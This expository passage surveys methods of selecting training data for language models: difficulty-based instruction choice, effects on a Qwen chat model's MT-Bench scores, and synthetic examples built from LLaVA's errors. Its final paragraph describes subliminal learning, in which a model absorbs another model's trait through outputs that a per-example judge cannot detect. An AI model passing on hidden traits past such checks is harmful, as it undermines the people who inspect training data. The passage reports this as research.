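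Difficulty is another property of an example that depends on the model being trained. Li and colleagues define a hard instruction as one on which the 19 models' responses got low average ratings. A filter that kept only highly rated responses would tend to favour easy instructions, whereas favouring hard ones worked here. They avoid this problem by choosing instructions for difficulty and then responses for quality.

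Their results also depended on the starting model. One Qwen chat model scored 7.14 on MT-Bench before this training and 6.79 after training on random examples. It scored 7.13 when trained on the combined selection instead. On a second benchmark, the same selection improved the model's score from 81.6 to 85.2. For a model that is already well trained, a good selection may do little more than prevent a decline on some tasks.

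The most direct way to match data to a model is to start from its mistakes. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues generated 9,009 new examples from 607 OK-VQA questions that LLaVA got wrong. Adding these to LLaVA's training data raised its score from 57.0 to 61.3, while adding the same number of real examples from the benchmark's training set lowered it to 54.3. A larger mixture of examples based on LLaVA's mistakes also improved versions built on two other language models, though by less, so the models share some weaknesses. A judge that rated the examples only for correctness would have had no basis for scoring the synthetic ones above the real ones.

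Some properties of training examples may not be visible in the text at all. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output can pick up a trait of that model, such as a preference for a certain animal, even when the text has nothing to do with the trait. A judge that reads the examples one by one would find nothing to reject. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) examines this effect, which seems to require that both models start from the same or nearly the same weights.
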